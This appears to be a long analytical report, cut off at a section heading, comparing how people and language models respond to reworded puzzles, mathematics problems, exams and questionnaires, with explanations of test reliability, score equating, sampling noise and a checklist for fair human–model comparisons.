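| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
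| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did about as well as adults on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but worse than children on puzzles with symbols. People saw the same kinds of puzzle in the same order in each alphabet, starting with the Latin one, so practice may have hidden a small drop in their scores. The models had the same chance to benefit from practice, because each prompt included their earlier answers.

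Defenders of the models argued that scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy on one such test when it could run code to count positions in the alphabet, and did significantly worse without code. Trouble with counting is a good explanation for some of the failures, but probably not all. Stevenson and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 could identify the letters or symbols before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, but solved fewer analogies with symbols.

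Lewis and Mitchell's other puzzle is a grid of digits with one missing. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, although it could say where the blank was in a simple check. Difficulty counting in an altered alphabet also cannot explain this drop, since the puzzle uses digits. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the accuracy of people or GPT-4.

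All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers asked them for short answers without written working. The results are strong evidence about those models under those conditions, but newer models that work through a problem before answering may be less sensitive to rewording.

### Language puzzles in disguised spelling

A more recent comparison includes such models. In linguistics olympiads, students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) disguised 82 of these puzzles by systematically swapping letters while keeping everything a solver needs. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so the swaps had to preserve the relationships between vowels. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that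 the same reasoning still solved them.

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and 48% on the disguised versions. Models were more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning, but they were still sensitive to the disguise. Claude 3.7 scored 44% on disguised puzzles when it reasoned at length and 30% when it did not.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 172 people each received either an original or a disguised puzzle. People performed 5.7% worse on the disguised ones. The models' scores fell further, by 11 percentage points, or nearly a fifth of the original score. But the trial used only six puzzles, chosen because beginners could solve them, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

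Changing the spelling also made it harder for the models to use their knowledge of the languages, which most people never had. When the researchers removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated an English sentence into Welsh. Part of the models' drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing this shortcut. That part is a reason to distrust the original score, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar spelling disrupts the models' reasoning.

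### Everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) is the broadest test of the claim that people and models fail in similar ways. The first version, from June 2026, covered 25 models and a retest of 49 people. A revision dated October reports 46 models and 70 retested people, although its methods section still gives the earlier numbers.

The main experiment used 433 short scenarios, each with a missing word or phrase and two options for filling it in. For example, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant chooses whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north. In the revised paper, 142 people averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 58% on questions about compass directions to nearby objects, such as paintings, and 64% when the objects were distant, such as cities.

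Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, easily beat people, scoring 90% and 87%. Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model, scored only 61% but matched people's results most closely. Its average performance on each type of question correlated with people's at 0.89.

In a follow-up experiment, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove. When stew replaced the coffee, a change that should not matter, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. Studdiford and Lupyan count the other answer as an error because the stew is not on the stove. But a reader might reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, just as survey respondents read meaning into a choice of words. The researchers accept that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous and asked only for the more likely answer. The questions about compass directions are better evidence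 of error because they leave less room for interpretation.

The retest was meant to show whether people's mistakes came from more than inattention. Later in the same session, participants retried the questions they had missed, then explained their answers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.60 between people's accuracy on the two occasions, and says that missing a question multiplied the odds of missing it again by 3.84. Calculating that increase requires repeating some questions that people first answered correctly, but the paper describes repeating only the ones they missed. Participants may also have remembered their first answers. The retest makes pure guessing unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how stable people's reasoning is, and repeating only missed questions cannot show how often people abandon a correct answer.

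Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models share a mechanism they call pattern matching. On this view, people respond to the whole situation, including details that an abstract rule would ignore. To test the idea in models, the researchers examined attention heads, which are components that carry information between parts of a text. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether a problem involved a painting or a mountain, and others responded mainly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads reduced the match between the model's answers and people's accuracy more than switching off the relation heads or a random selection of heads.

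This experiment shows that content-sensitive components help produce humanlike answers in the models examined. It provides much less evidence about people, whose internal processes the researchers could not manipulate. Switching off the content heads also harmed the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost similarity may reflect general damage. Similar behaviour can also come from training. Commenting on a different study in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Brown University researcher Jake Russin pointed out that training on human language rewards models for imitating people. The data support the claim that people and many models are similarly sensitive to content, but a shared mechanism remains a hypothesis.

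### Altered mathematics problems

Critics of models' reasoning often cite *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school mathematics problems. Models lost more accuracy when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced every model's score significantly. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

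The study compared models' scores on altered problems with their scores on the originals, but it had no human control group. No published experiment appears to have given people the same sets of problems, so we don't know whether the changes would have lowered people's scores less than the models'.

A control might well find some effect, since larger numbers make mental arithmetic harder and a reader of the kiwi problem may wonder why the small kiwis are mentioned. Research on children also suggests this. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites work by Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs on how well children solve word problems with and without irrelevant information. In a well-known French study from around 1980, most of the primary school pupils who were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats used those numbers to calculate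 the captain's age. Children's mistakes are a poor baseline for systems that people may use in place of educated adults, but they show that people can also treat every number in a problem as relevant.

The size of the effect in models is also disputed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the results and found the difference between variants statistically insignificant. It also introduced a measure of how large the numbers in a problem are, since altered problems may require harder arithmetic. The re-evaluation weakens the claim that changing only the names and numbers exposes a failure of reasoning, but it left out recent models.

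Newer studies have better ways of comparing versions of a problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each misleading clause with a harmless one that contains the same numbers, which helps separate the effect of a tempting calculation from the effect of extra text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changes the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* in seven ways, each at five levels of severity. With these designs, researchers can identify more precisely what makes a model fail, but they would need people's scores on the same items to tell whether the failure is unusual.

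Having people check that a reworded problem keeps the same answer does not provide a human baseline, because the problem may still have become harder. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), two computer science students verified that disguised logic questions meant the same as the originals. The disguises cut models' scores by between 41% and 49% on average, and the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering. But one disguise replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, an arbitrary code that would probably make the questions harder for most people too.

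### Which changes affect people, models or both

People and models are both less accurate when a problem's content conflicts with logic. This is the best-supported similarity because the same problems produced the effect in both. Irrelevant details in everyday scenarios also affect both, although the strongest models make fewer errors than people. Disguised spelling seems to lower people's accuracy a little and models' accuracy more.

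Using unfamiliar alphabets or moving the blank reduced accuracy only for the models, at least on easy puzzles and with models from 2024 or earlier. However, average scores can hide individual changes that cancel out.

None of the comparisons clearly identifies a change that lowers the accuracy of people but not models. Replacing natural frequencies with percentages and using harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi are plausible candidates, because both require calculation and memory that software might handle easily. To find out, researchers would need to give both versions of each problem to people and current models under the same conditions. Altered mathematics problems, which critics cite as evidence against models, need the same test because their effect on people is unknown.

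## How much a person's test score varies between forms and sittings

Comparing scores on a test and its reworded version is fair only if the two are equally hard. Exam boards face this problem whenever they write a new version, or form, of an exam. They have measured how much people's scores vary from one form or sitting to the next, which gives a human baseline for changes in a model's total score on a benchmark.

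### True scores and error

Classical test theory treats every score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get over countless repetitions of the test, with no learning or memory in between. The error is the difference between one score and that average. Traub and Rowley (1991) point out in *Reliability* that "error" here means uncertainty, not a mistake. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) lists some causes of error on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. A test taker may be more tired or anxious on one day than another, know more about the topics in one edition, or guess more answers correctly.

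The theory assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores, so the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the observed scores. As in generalizability theory, reliability is the share that comes from real differences, here between people's true scores. The remaining share is error. Multiplying it by the observed variance and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement, the expected spread of one person's scores around that person's true score:

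standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose an exam's scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 100 and a reliability of 0.90. Error accounts for a tenth of the variance of 10,000, so the standard error is √1,000, or about 32 points. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991) also applies the standard error to differences between scores. Each sitting has its own error, so the difference between one person's scores on two sittings has an error variance of 2,000 and an SD of about 45. If the errors follow a bell curve and the person's true score stays the same, the two scores will be at least 30 points apart half the time, and at least 88 points apart one time in 20.

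An exam's reliability depends on who takes it, just as the loss adjusters' reliability depended on the houses. If the SD were only 50 among applicants to a selective university, the same standard error of 32 would give a reliability of 0.60. For the same reason, a reliability coefficient calculated from people's answers to a personality questionnaire, for example, doesn't show how consistently a model would answer it.

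### What each kind of reliability includes

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes reliability as the consistency of scores across replications of a measurement procedure. Researchers can replicate a test in several ways, and each way captures different errors.

Internal consistency measures how well the parts of a test agree within one sitting. It reflects lucky guesses and questions that happen to suit a particular person, but not the effect of a bad day, because a headache may lower performance on every part. A standard error calculated from internal consistency also leaves out that effect. Mind Resources' *Test Reliability*, a manual for a set of school tests, calculates its standard errors this way.

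Alternate-form reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent forms. It reflects chance differences in which questions appear and, if the sittings are on different days, changes in health, mood and effort. The testing standards that the American Psychological Association publishes with two other bodies note that this definition assumes that taking the first form doesn't affect performance on the second.

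Strict test-retest reliability comes from giving people the same questions twice. It reflects score differences between occasions but not those caused by the choice of questions, and people's memory of their earlier answers can inflate it, as in the repeat studies of experts. People who retake a large exam normally get new questions, so published retest figures for such exams reflect both sources of error.

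Estimates of the GRE's reliability can vary with the method used. ETS reports reliabilities of 0.87 for verbal reasoning and 0.94 for quantitative reasoning, estimated with a statistical model of the answers. In course slides on psychological measurement, Newsom (2025) cites retest reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.91. Error makes up 13% of the variance in verbal scores by the first method and 18% by the second. The difference doesn't isolate day-to-day variation, because people who retake the exam are not typical test takers and ETS shortened the GRE in 2023.

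The contrast is larger in the essay section, where two ratings of the same essay agree about 97% of the time, but the reliability of the writing score is only 0.76 when ETS compares people's scores at different sittings. Most of the error therefore probably comes from differences in the writer's performance and the topic, which a study of agreement between markers would not measure.

### Published figures for the GRE and SAT

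The SAT is an American college admission exam. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) requires each section of every version to have an estimated reliability of at least 0.90. The table compares the two exams. For the SAT, the last column is the published error multiplied by √2.

| Score | Scale | Reliability | Standard error of measurement | SD of the difference between two scores |
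|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 130–170 | 0.87 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 130–170 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| GRE writing | 0–6 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| SAT reading and writing | 200–800 | at least 0.90 | about 19 | about 28 |
| SAT math | 200–800 | at least 0.90 | about 21 | about 29 |

ETS advises universities to treat a gap between two applicants as meaningful, with 95% confidence, only if it exceeds twice the figure in the last column. For verbal reasoning, that threshold is 9 points, slightly more than the SD of 8.75 that ETS chose when it set the scale in 2011. The error also varies with the score. It is 4.3 points at a verbal score of 130 but 2.5 at 160.

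The SAT figures come from a simulation that generated answers for batches of 10,000 students, each with a known ability. It left out effects such as poor sleep and panic, so real scores probably vary more. Even so, between 6% and 8% of the simulated students met College Board's college-readiness benchmark for a section on one version and missed it on another. As with the fingerprint examiners' decisions, small variations matter most close to a boundary.

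### Gains on retaking

Scores tend to rise at a second sitting. Education Week (2018) reports an average gain of 46 points on the SAT, which researchers attributed to learning or familiarity with the test. The data predate the exam's return to a 1600-point scale, so the gain does not translate directly to today's scale. For the GRE, Newsom's slides give average gains of 1.49 points in verbal reasoning and 1.43 in quantitative reasoning.

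A gain that everyone shares isn't noise and doesn't change the reliability coefficient. But the average GRE gain is much smaller than the typical random difference between two sittings. If everyone's true verbal score rose by 1.49 points, about a third of people would still score lower the second time. *SAT Prep*, from the test-preparation firm Manhattan Review, cites College Board figures for an older SAT in which 55% of students improved, 35% did worse and 10% stayed the same.

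Part of the gain may be due to chance, because people who were unlucky the first time have more reason to try again. In the worked example, with a reliability of 0.90, students who score 100 points below average should score about 10 points higher at the next sitting without learning anything, because some of their low score was bad luck. This helps explain why, in figures from the American Economic Association, low scorers gained 91 points on the SAT and high scorers only 22, though low scorers may also have had more to learn.

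Colleges turn some of this noise into bias when they consider only a student's best score. *Take Two* (Goodman, 2019) found that nearly 75% of four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they do this. With a standard error of 32, the higher of two scores is on average about 18 points above the true score. Only about half of students retake the exam, and Goodman found that students from low-income families retake it less often, so fewer of them get this advantage. A developer who ran a benchmark several times and published only the best score would overstate the model's performance in the same way.

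### How test makers equate forms

Equating adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between forms. In the simplest method, two large random groups each take a different form. If the first group averages 70% and the second 65%, the second form is harder, and 65% on it is equivalent to about 70% on the first.

College Board measures the difficulty of each digital SAT question before counting it toward students' scores. It puts four unscored questions into each section of the exam, and at least 1,000 students answer each new question. A statistical model then places all the questions on a common scale of difficulty, and software assembles them into versions of the exam that should produce similar distributions of scores.

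Many SAT questions are variants generated from one template, much like the altered math problems that researchers give to AI models. College Board checks whether the variants are equally hard by estimating the share of students who would answer each tested variant correctly. If the estimates for a template span more than 10 percentage points, it withdraws the template and every question made from it.

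Researchers who reword a benchmark seldom equate scores between versions. They usually report the raw percentage of correct answers, which ETS warns against comparing between forms. ETS gives unequated percentages for topics within its physics test, and explains in its guide that 80% in classical mechanics on one edition is not equivalent to 80% on another.

Equating would change how we interpret a model's lower score on a reworded benchmark. Suppose ten models lose an average of five points on the new version and one of them loses eight. An exam board would attribute five of those eight points to the difficulty of the form and only three to that model's error. This would be reasonable if people also found the new version harder. But if people's scores stayed the same, the five points would reflect a weakness that the models share, and equating on the models' scores would hide it. This is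 another reason to test people on both versions.

Changes in the testing procedure can have a larger effect than a change of form. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar et al., 2025) tested models on questions from the SAT, GRE and other exams. On one type of SAT question, GPT-5 scored 31.7% when the prompt included five worked examples and 76.1% when it told the model to explore several lines of reasoning. The closest human equivalent of this change is probably giving someone scratch paper and extra time, so the standard error of the SAT is the wrong comparison. The lower score is surprisingly poor for a model that does well on harder mathematics, and may partly reflect how the researchers set or marked the questions.

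### Exam error and benchmark error

A model that answers 90% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. This estimates how much the score would vary between different sets of 500 similar questions. The same formula gives 4.2 points for a person who gets 90% on 50 questions, which is the number that count in the SAT's reading and writing section. The person's percentage is about three times as uncertain because the exam is a tenth as long. Exam boards reduce this error somewhat by giving every form the same mix of topics and difficulty.

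The longer the test, the less likely it is that chance explains a given drop in score. In the linguistics puzzles described earlier, disguised spelling reduced the best models' scores from about 59% to 48%. A person's score could easily fall that far by chance between two 50-question exams, because the difference would have an SD of about 10 points. With 500 questions in each exam, the SD would be about 3 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A longer benchmark reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a difference in difficulty between the two versions.

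Rewording the same questions instead of drawing new ones avoids much of the sampling error. The remaining variation depends on how many answers change. If 50 of 500 answers switch between right and wrong, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, the total will typically move by about 7 questions, or 1.4 percentage points. Some reported effects of rewording are no larger than this, and others are far larger. Among the studies from 2025 and 2026 already described, paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy in the test on tissue slides, while disguising logic questions cut scores by more than 40%.

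### Why a reliable test can still get different answers

ETS defines reliability as the degree to which test takers would keep "the same relative standing" if they took the test again. People can keep their rank while many of their answers change, just as the tissue-slide models kept their accuracy.

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and each person has a fixed chance of answering any one of them correctly. These chances average 70% across people, with an SD of 15 percentage points. Differences between people contribute a variance of 225 to the total scores and random error contributes 18.75, so the reliability is 225 / 243.75, or 0.92. Even with reliability this high, someone with a 70% chance would switch between right and wrong on an average of 42% of the questions at a second sitting. Real test takers switch less often because they know some answers for certain, but how much less often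 can't be calculated from the reliability alone.

Claude Opus 4.7's repeated ratings of the same summaries agreed 91.6% of the time. This figure measures how often its answers match, so it should be compared with studies in which people judge the same items twice, such as the test of fingerprint examiners, rather than with an exam's reliability of 0.90.

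## What makes human and model consistency hard to compare

Even when people and models answer the same questions repeatedly, the results may not be comparable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave 60 people and four models the same personality questionnaires. The people answered them twice, two weeks apart, and each model answered them 100 times. The researchers concluded that people's personality scores are much more stable than models'. Several features of the study make it hard to tell whether this is true, and other comparisons share many of these features.

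### Whether a model counts as one person or many

Wang and colleagues treated each model as one individual and its 100 runs as repeated measurements of that individual. In their experiment on changed instructions, Li and colleagues instead treated each run as a separate person, comparing answers from ten different people with 100 answers from one model.

The second choice compares different components of noise. Disagreement between people includes level noise and stable pattern noise, which runs of one model cannot show. A model would therefore look more consistent than a crowd even if it were as changeable as each person in it. Comparing a model's runs with one person's repeated answers is fairer. Treating runs as people makes sense mainly when somebody uses the model to imitate a population, for example to predict survey results.

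Researchers also need to specify which model they tested. The personality study lists one of its four models as "Deepseek-V3/R1", but V3 and R1 are separate models. If the 100 runs included both, some of the difference between the two models would be counted as inconsistency within a single model.

### Memory

A model in a new session has no record of its earlier answers, but the people in the personality study could remember theirs. They completed seven questionnaires, with more than 500 questions, in a day. Four were versions of the same questionnaire with different wording. Someone who had just described themselves as outgoing could easily remember this when rating their similarity to an outgoing person in the next version. Their consistency across wordings is therefore weak evidence that wording does not affect people's answers.

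Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one version of the instructions for a task, but that design can't show which individuals would have answered differently under another version. Another option is to include a model's earlier answers in the prompt, as Stevenson and colleagues did with their analogy puzzles. This only approximates human memory, because people forget earlier answers that a transcript would keep.

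### Temperature

Whoever runs a model can choose how random its answers are by setting its temperature. In the earlier example, a model at a temperature of 1 had a 70% probability of answering "yes" and a 30% probability of answering "no", so two answers to the same prompt would match 58% of the time. They would match 74% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always at 0. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less consistent than a person by changing the temperature.

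Temperature also affects which kind of inconsistency appears. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48%. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers yes to the first wording and no to the second, so its answers vary with the wording but not between runs. At a temperature of 1, two answers match about half the time whether or not the wording changes, so the rewording seems to have almost no effect.

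Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, the default for two of their models. Wang and colleagues report fixing the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. If every run had the same seed and prompt, the answers should normally have been identical, so it is unclear why the scores varied. Tests are usually most informative at the temperature the model's users will have. Testing a second temperature shows how far the result depends on that choice.

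### A correlation and a variance

Wang and colleagues measured people's stability by the correlation between their first and second scores, which ranged from 0.716 to 0.931 across traits and questionnaires. For models, they used the variance of the scores over 100 runs, which ranged from 0.97 to 14.62. These figures cannot be ranked against each other because the correlation, like exam reliability, depends on how much people differ from one another, whereas the variance measures only how much scores vary between runs, in squared points.

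The paper says that the variance for individual people "approached zero", but this is hard to reconcile with its correlations. On the original version of its main questionnaire, each trait has 12 questions with answers worth 1 to 5 points, so scores run from 12 to 60. Suppose people's scores have an SD of 8. By the formula for the standard error of measurement, the lowest correlation on that questionnaire, 0.764, implies an error variance of

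(1 − 0.764) × 8² ≈ 15

and the highest, 0.903, implies about 6. The models' variances on the same questionnaire ranged from 1.4 to 11.9, so people would be no steadier than the models. If the SD were only 4, the human figures would fall to between about 1.6 and 3.8, and most of the models' figures would be higher. Without people's SD, the correlations don't settle the question.

We can also calculate a reliability for the models by treating them as four test takers. It is about 0.95 for agreeableness, compared with 0.76 for people, but only about 0.76 for extraversion, compared with 0.89 for people. Four models are far too few for a good estimate, and the researchers deliberately chose models that differed in size and language. But the calculation shows that whether people or models look more consistent can depend on the measure. A fairer study would use the same measure for both, such as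 the average number of points by which a score moves between two sittings.

### Ten people and a hundred samples

The Jensen–Shannon divergence tends to be larger in small samples. Even if rewording has no effect, two groups of people will rarely give exactly the same mix of answers. For each text and instruction, Li and colleagues had ten people's answers but 100 from each model. They acknowledge that the smaller human sample may have raised the human figure.

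The size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose two samples of *n* answers come from the same population, in which the probability of choosing label *i* is *p*ᵢ. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the shares of the two samples with that label. When the samples are fairly similar, the divergence is approximately

⅛ × the sum over all labels of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *p*ᵢ

Each share has a sampling variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*. The samples are independent, so the average value of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² is twice that variance. Substituting this into the formula cancels *p*ᵢ and leaves (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(4*n*) for each label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the total for *k* labels is

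expected divergence ≈ (*k* − 1) / (4*n*)

This is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With five labels, it gives 0.10 for samples of ten people and 0.01 for samples of 100 model answers, so people would seem ten times as sensitive to wording as the model even if wording affected neither. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for the Jensen–Shannon distance, these values are about 0.38 and 0.12.

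The formula is approximate and works best when every label receives several answers, but ten answers spread over five labels average only two each. If people rarely use some labels, the expected divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

One solution is to draw ten of the model's answers at random, calculate the divergence, and average the result over many draws. Another is to give two groups of people the same wording and measure how much their answers differ. Only divergence above that level is evidence that a new wording matters.

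### Questions chosen because models fail them

Critics often illustrate the brittleness of AI with failures that somebody searched for. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how slight alterations to a picture of an orange led software to classify it as a power drill. Such an example shows that a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Suppose people and a model each change their answers on 10% of questions, independently of each other. If a researcher keeps only the questions where the model changed its answer, the model's rate becomes 100% and people's stays at 10%.

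The choice of problems can also make people look worse than they usually are. The disease problem and Wason's card puzzle are famous because they mislead people, so results on them are weak evidence of how people handle ordinary questions.

The choice of test items can bias the comparison in ways that are hard to notice. Li and colleagues chose six of the ten instructions in their human study by how much those instructions had changed the models' answers. They included large, medium and small effects, which is fairer than testing only the most disruptive instructions. But the mix still reflected what affects models, and might have left out changes that affect people more. Choosing questions and rewordings at random from the task of interest, before any person or model answers them, avoids favouring either side.

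### Who the people are

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* objects that researchers examine the performance of AI systems sceptically but pay much less attention to how they chose and scored the human participants. It warns of "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. An example is comparing a model that changes its diagnosis with an imaginary doctor who never does, when the pathologists described earlier repeated only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia.

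A human noise baseline can also be too low, or come from the wrong people. Li and colleagues paid crowd workers £9 an hour, accepted only those with approval ratings above 99%, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The people in the personality study were aged 18 to 30 and had at least a bachelor's degree. Neither group can show how consistent a doctor or an underwriter would be. Excluding careless workers makes sense in a study of how careful readers respond to wording, but an organisation that can't screen its staff this way should expect noisier judgments.

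*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. A report that uses a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications and a summary of their scores. For full credit, it must also explain how the company recruited them, how uncertain the results are, and how the human test differed from the model's. For example, companies sometimes shorten the human test to save money. The standard cites 2025 work on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, who advise setting the sample size with a power calculation, an estimate of how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

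These requirements would also suit studies of consistency. However, McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only how well a baseline is reported, so a fully reported baseline may still be a poor one.

### Errors in the answer key

Many studies measure changes in accuracy, often against human labels. A 2024 noise audit of two common-sense benchmarks examined how reliable such labels are. In one benchmark, models must decide whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" are plausible. Its creators had published a single label for each sentence. The auditors collected labels from five crowd workers for each of 2,000 sentences. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one disagreed with the rest on 497, and they split three to two on 254. Workers disagreed, for instance, about whether a dog could play volleyball.

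The auditors then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched each answer key.

| | All five agreed | One disagreed | Three-to-two split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five workers | 95 | 90 | 70 |
| Benchmark's published labels | 95 | 86 | 76 |

On sentences that people disagreed about, the choice of answer key changed ChatGPT's score by 4 to 6 points. The changes went in opposite directions, so its overall score, with the groups weighted by size, is between 90% and 91% with either key. Errors in the labels can therefore go unnoticed in an overall score.

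In the other benchmark, six researchers and doctoral students answered questions about situations such as camping and bad weather. Each usually matched the majority of the other five more than 85% of the time. In three of the four situations, level noise was smaller with true-or-false questions than with a four-point scale, even after the auditors reduced the scale to two categories. The format of the questions may therefore change how noisy people appear.

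Sharing the mistakes in an imperfect answer key also raises a test taker's score. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is 95% accurate, and so is the person or model taking the test. If their errors are unrelated, the test taker's answers will match the key on 90.5% of questions, but if their errors are the same, the answers will match on every question. People from the same background as the labellers could therefore outscore an equally accurate model. With several labels for each question, researchers can report results separately for questions with and without a clear answer.

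### How the answers are marked

A model may also appear inconsistent because the marking software fails to recognise correct answers written in a different form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. With one common scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with an SD of 28 percentage points. When a model grader compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the SD fell to 0.5 points. The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small an SD and is probably a typo for 1.7.

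This result is often relevant to claims about brittleness, but it isn't evidence about rigid answer matching, because the first method did not use written answers. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options and counted the most probable option as its choice. Questions about stories provide better evidence about matching. Rigid scoring compared the words of each answer with those of the correct one, and the ranking of models varied more between instructions than it did when a model graded the answers. On mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model grader's, so marking by fixed rules can work well.

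Some instability remained after better scoring. People checked a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, changing the instructions changed whether the answer was correct, and that share rose to 48% on a set of harder science questions. The models always picked the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain these changes. Hua and colleagues are right that poor scoring exaggerated the sensitivity of total scores, but their data do not show that individual answers are stable.

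In the personality study, one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, refused to answer some questions, which lowered its scores and increased their variance. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, chose option C on a questionnaire that offered only A and B. An on-screen form can prevent people from doing either. Refusals and invalid answers matter to users, but researchers should report them separately from changes of opinion.

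### Performance and competence

Firestone argues that comparisons of people and machines should separate competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). The distinction comes from linguistics, where a slip like "I swimmed yesterday" doesn't show that a speaker has never learned the past tense. Similarly, infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps because they control their hands poorly.

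To make comparisons fair, Firestone recommends giving machines some human limitations, giving people some of the machines' limitations, and adapting the task to each where necessary. In a consistency study, researchers could include a model's earlier answers in its prompt or stop people from looking back at theirs. They could also let people click an option and have the model write its answer, as long as they score both answers by meaning.

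Almost any failure could be blamed on a superficial limitation, so the best response is to remove the suspected limitation and test again. For instance, chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability. For a patient, though, performance matters, because knowledge that a doctor or model fails to use doesn't help. Whether to remove a limitation therefore depends on whether the study is about underlying ability or results in practice.

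### A checklist for a fair study

Suppose researchers want to know whether rewording a question changes insurance decisions more for claims staff or for models. They could design the study as follows:

- **Cases:** Draw claims at random from real files. Write the alternative wordings and have independent raters confirm that they ask the same thing, before testing any person or model.
- **People:** Recruit staff who normally decide such claims, and choose their number with a power calculation. Report their experience, pay, instructions and any exclusions.
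- **Models:** Record the exact versions. Use the temperature that customers will have, then repeat the test at zero.
- **Repeats:** Have every person and model judge each claim twice. Assign half the claims at random to keep the same wording and half to get a new one. The extra changes in the second half are the effect of rewording.
- **Memory:** Leave several weeks between people's two sittings, mix in other claims, and ask afterwards which ones they recognised. Start a new session for every model request.
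- **Presentation:** Give people and models the same documents and answer options, and list any differences that remain. Try the procedure on a small scale first, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines, recommends.
- **Marking:** Apply the same rules to everyone, without telling the markers whether an answer came from a person or a model. Count refusals and invalid answers separately.
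- **Analysis:** Compare the share of decisions that change, with a margin of error for both people and models. For measures that depend on sample size, use equal numbers of answers.
- **Data:** Publish every individual answer, so that others can check whether changes cancel out in the totals.

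## People and models given the same changes of instruction

Several researchers have compared how wording affects people and models by giving both the same instructions and changing the wording in the same ways. They have done this with ratings, labels and opinions, which often have no correct answer, so they usually measure how much the mix of answers shifts rather than how many answers become wrong.

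### Survey questions that sway people

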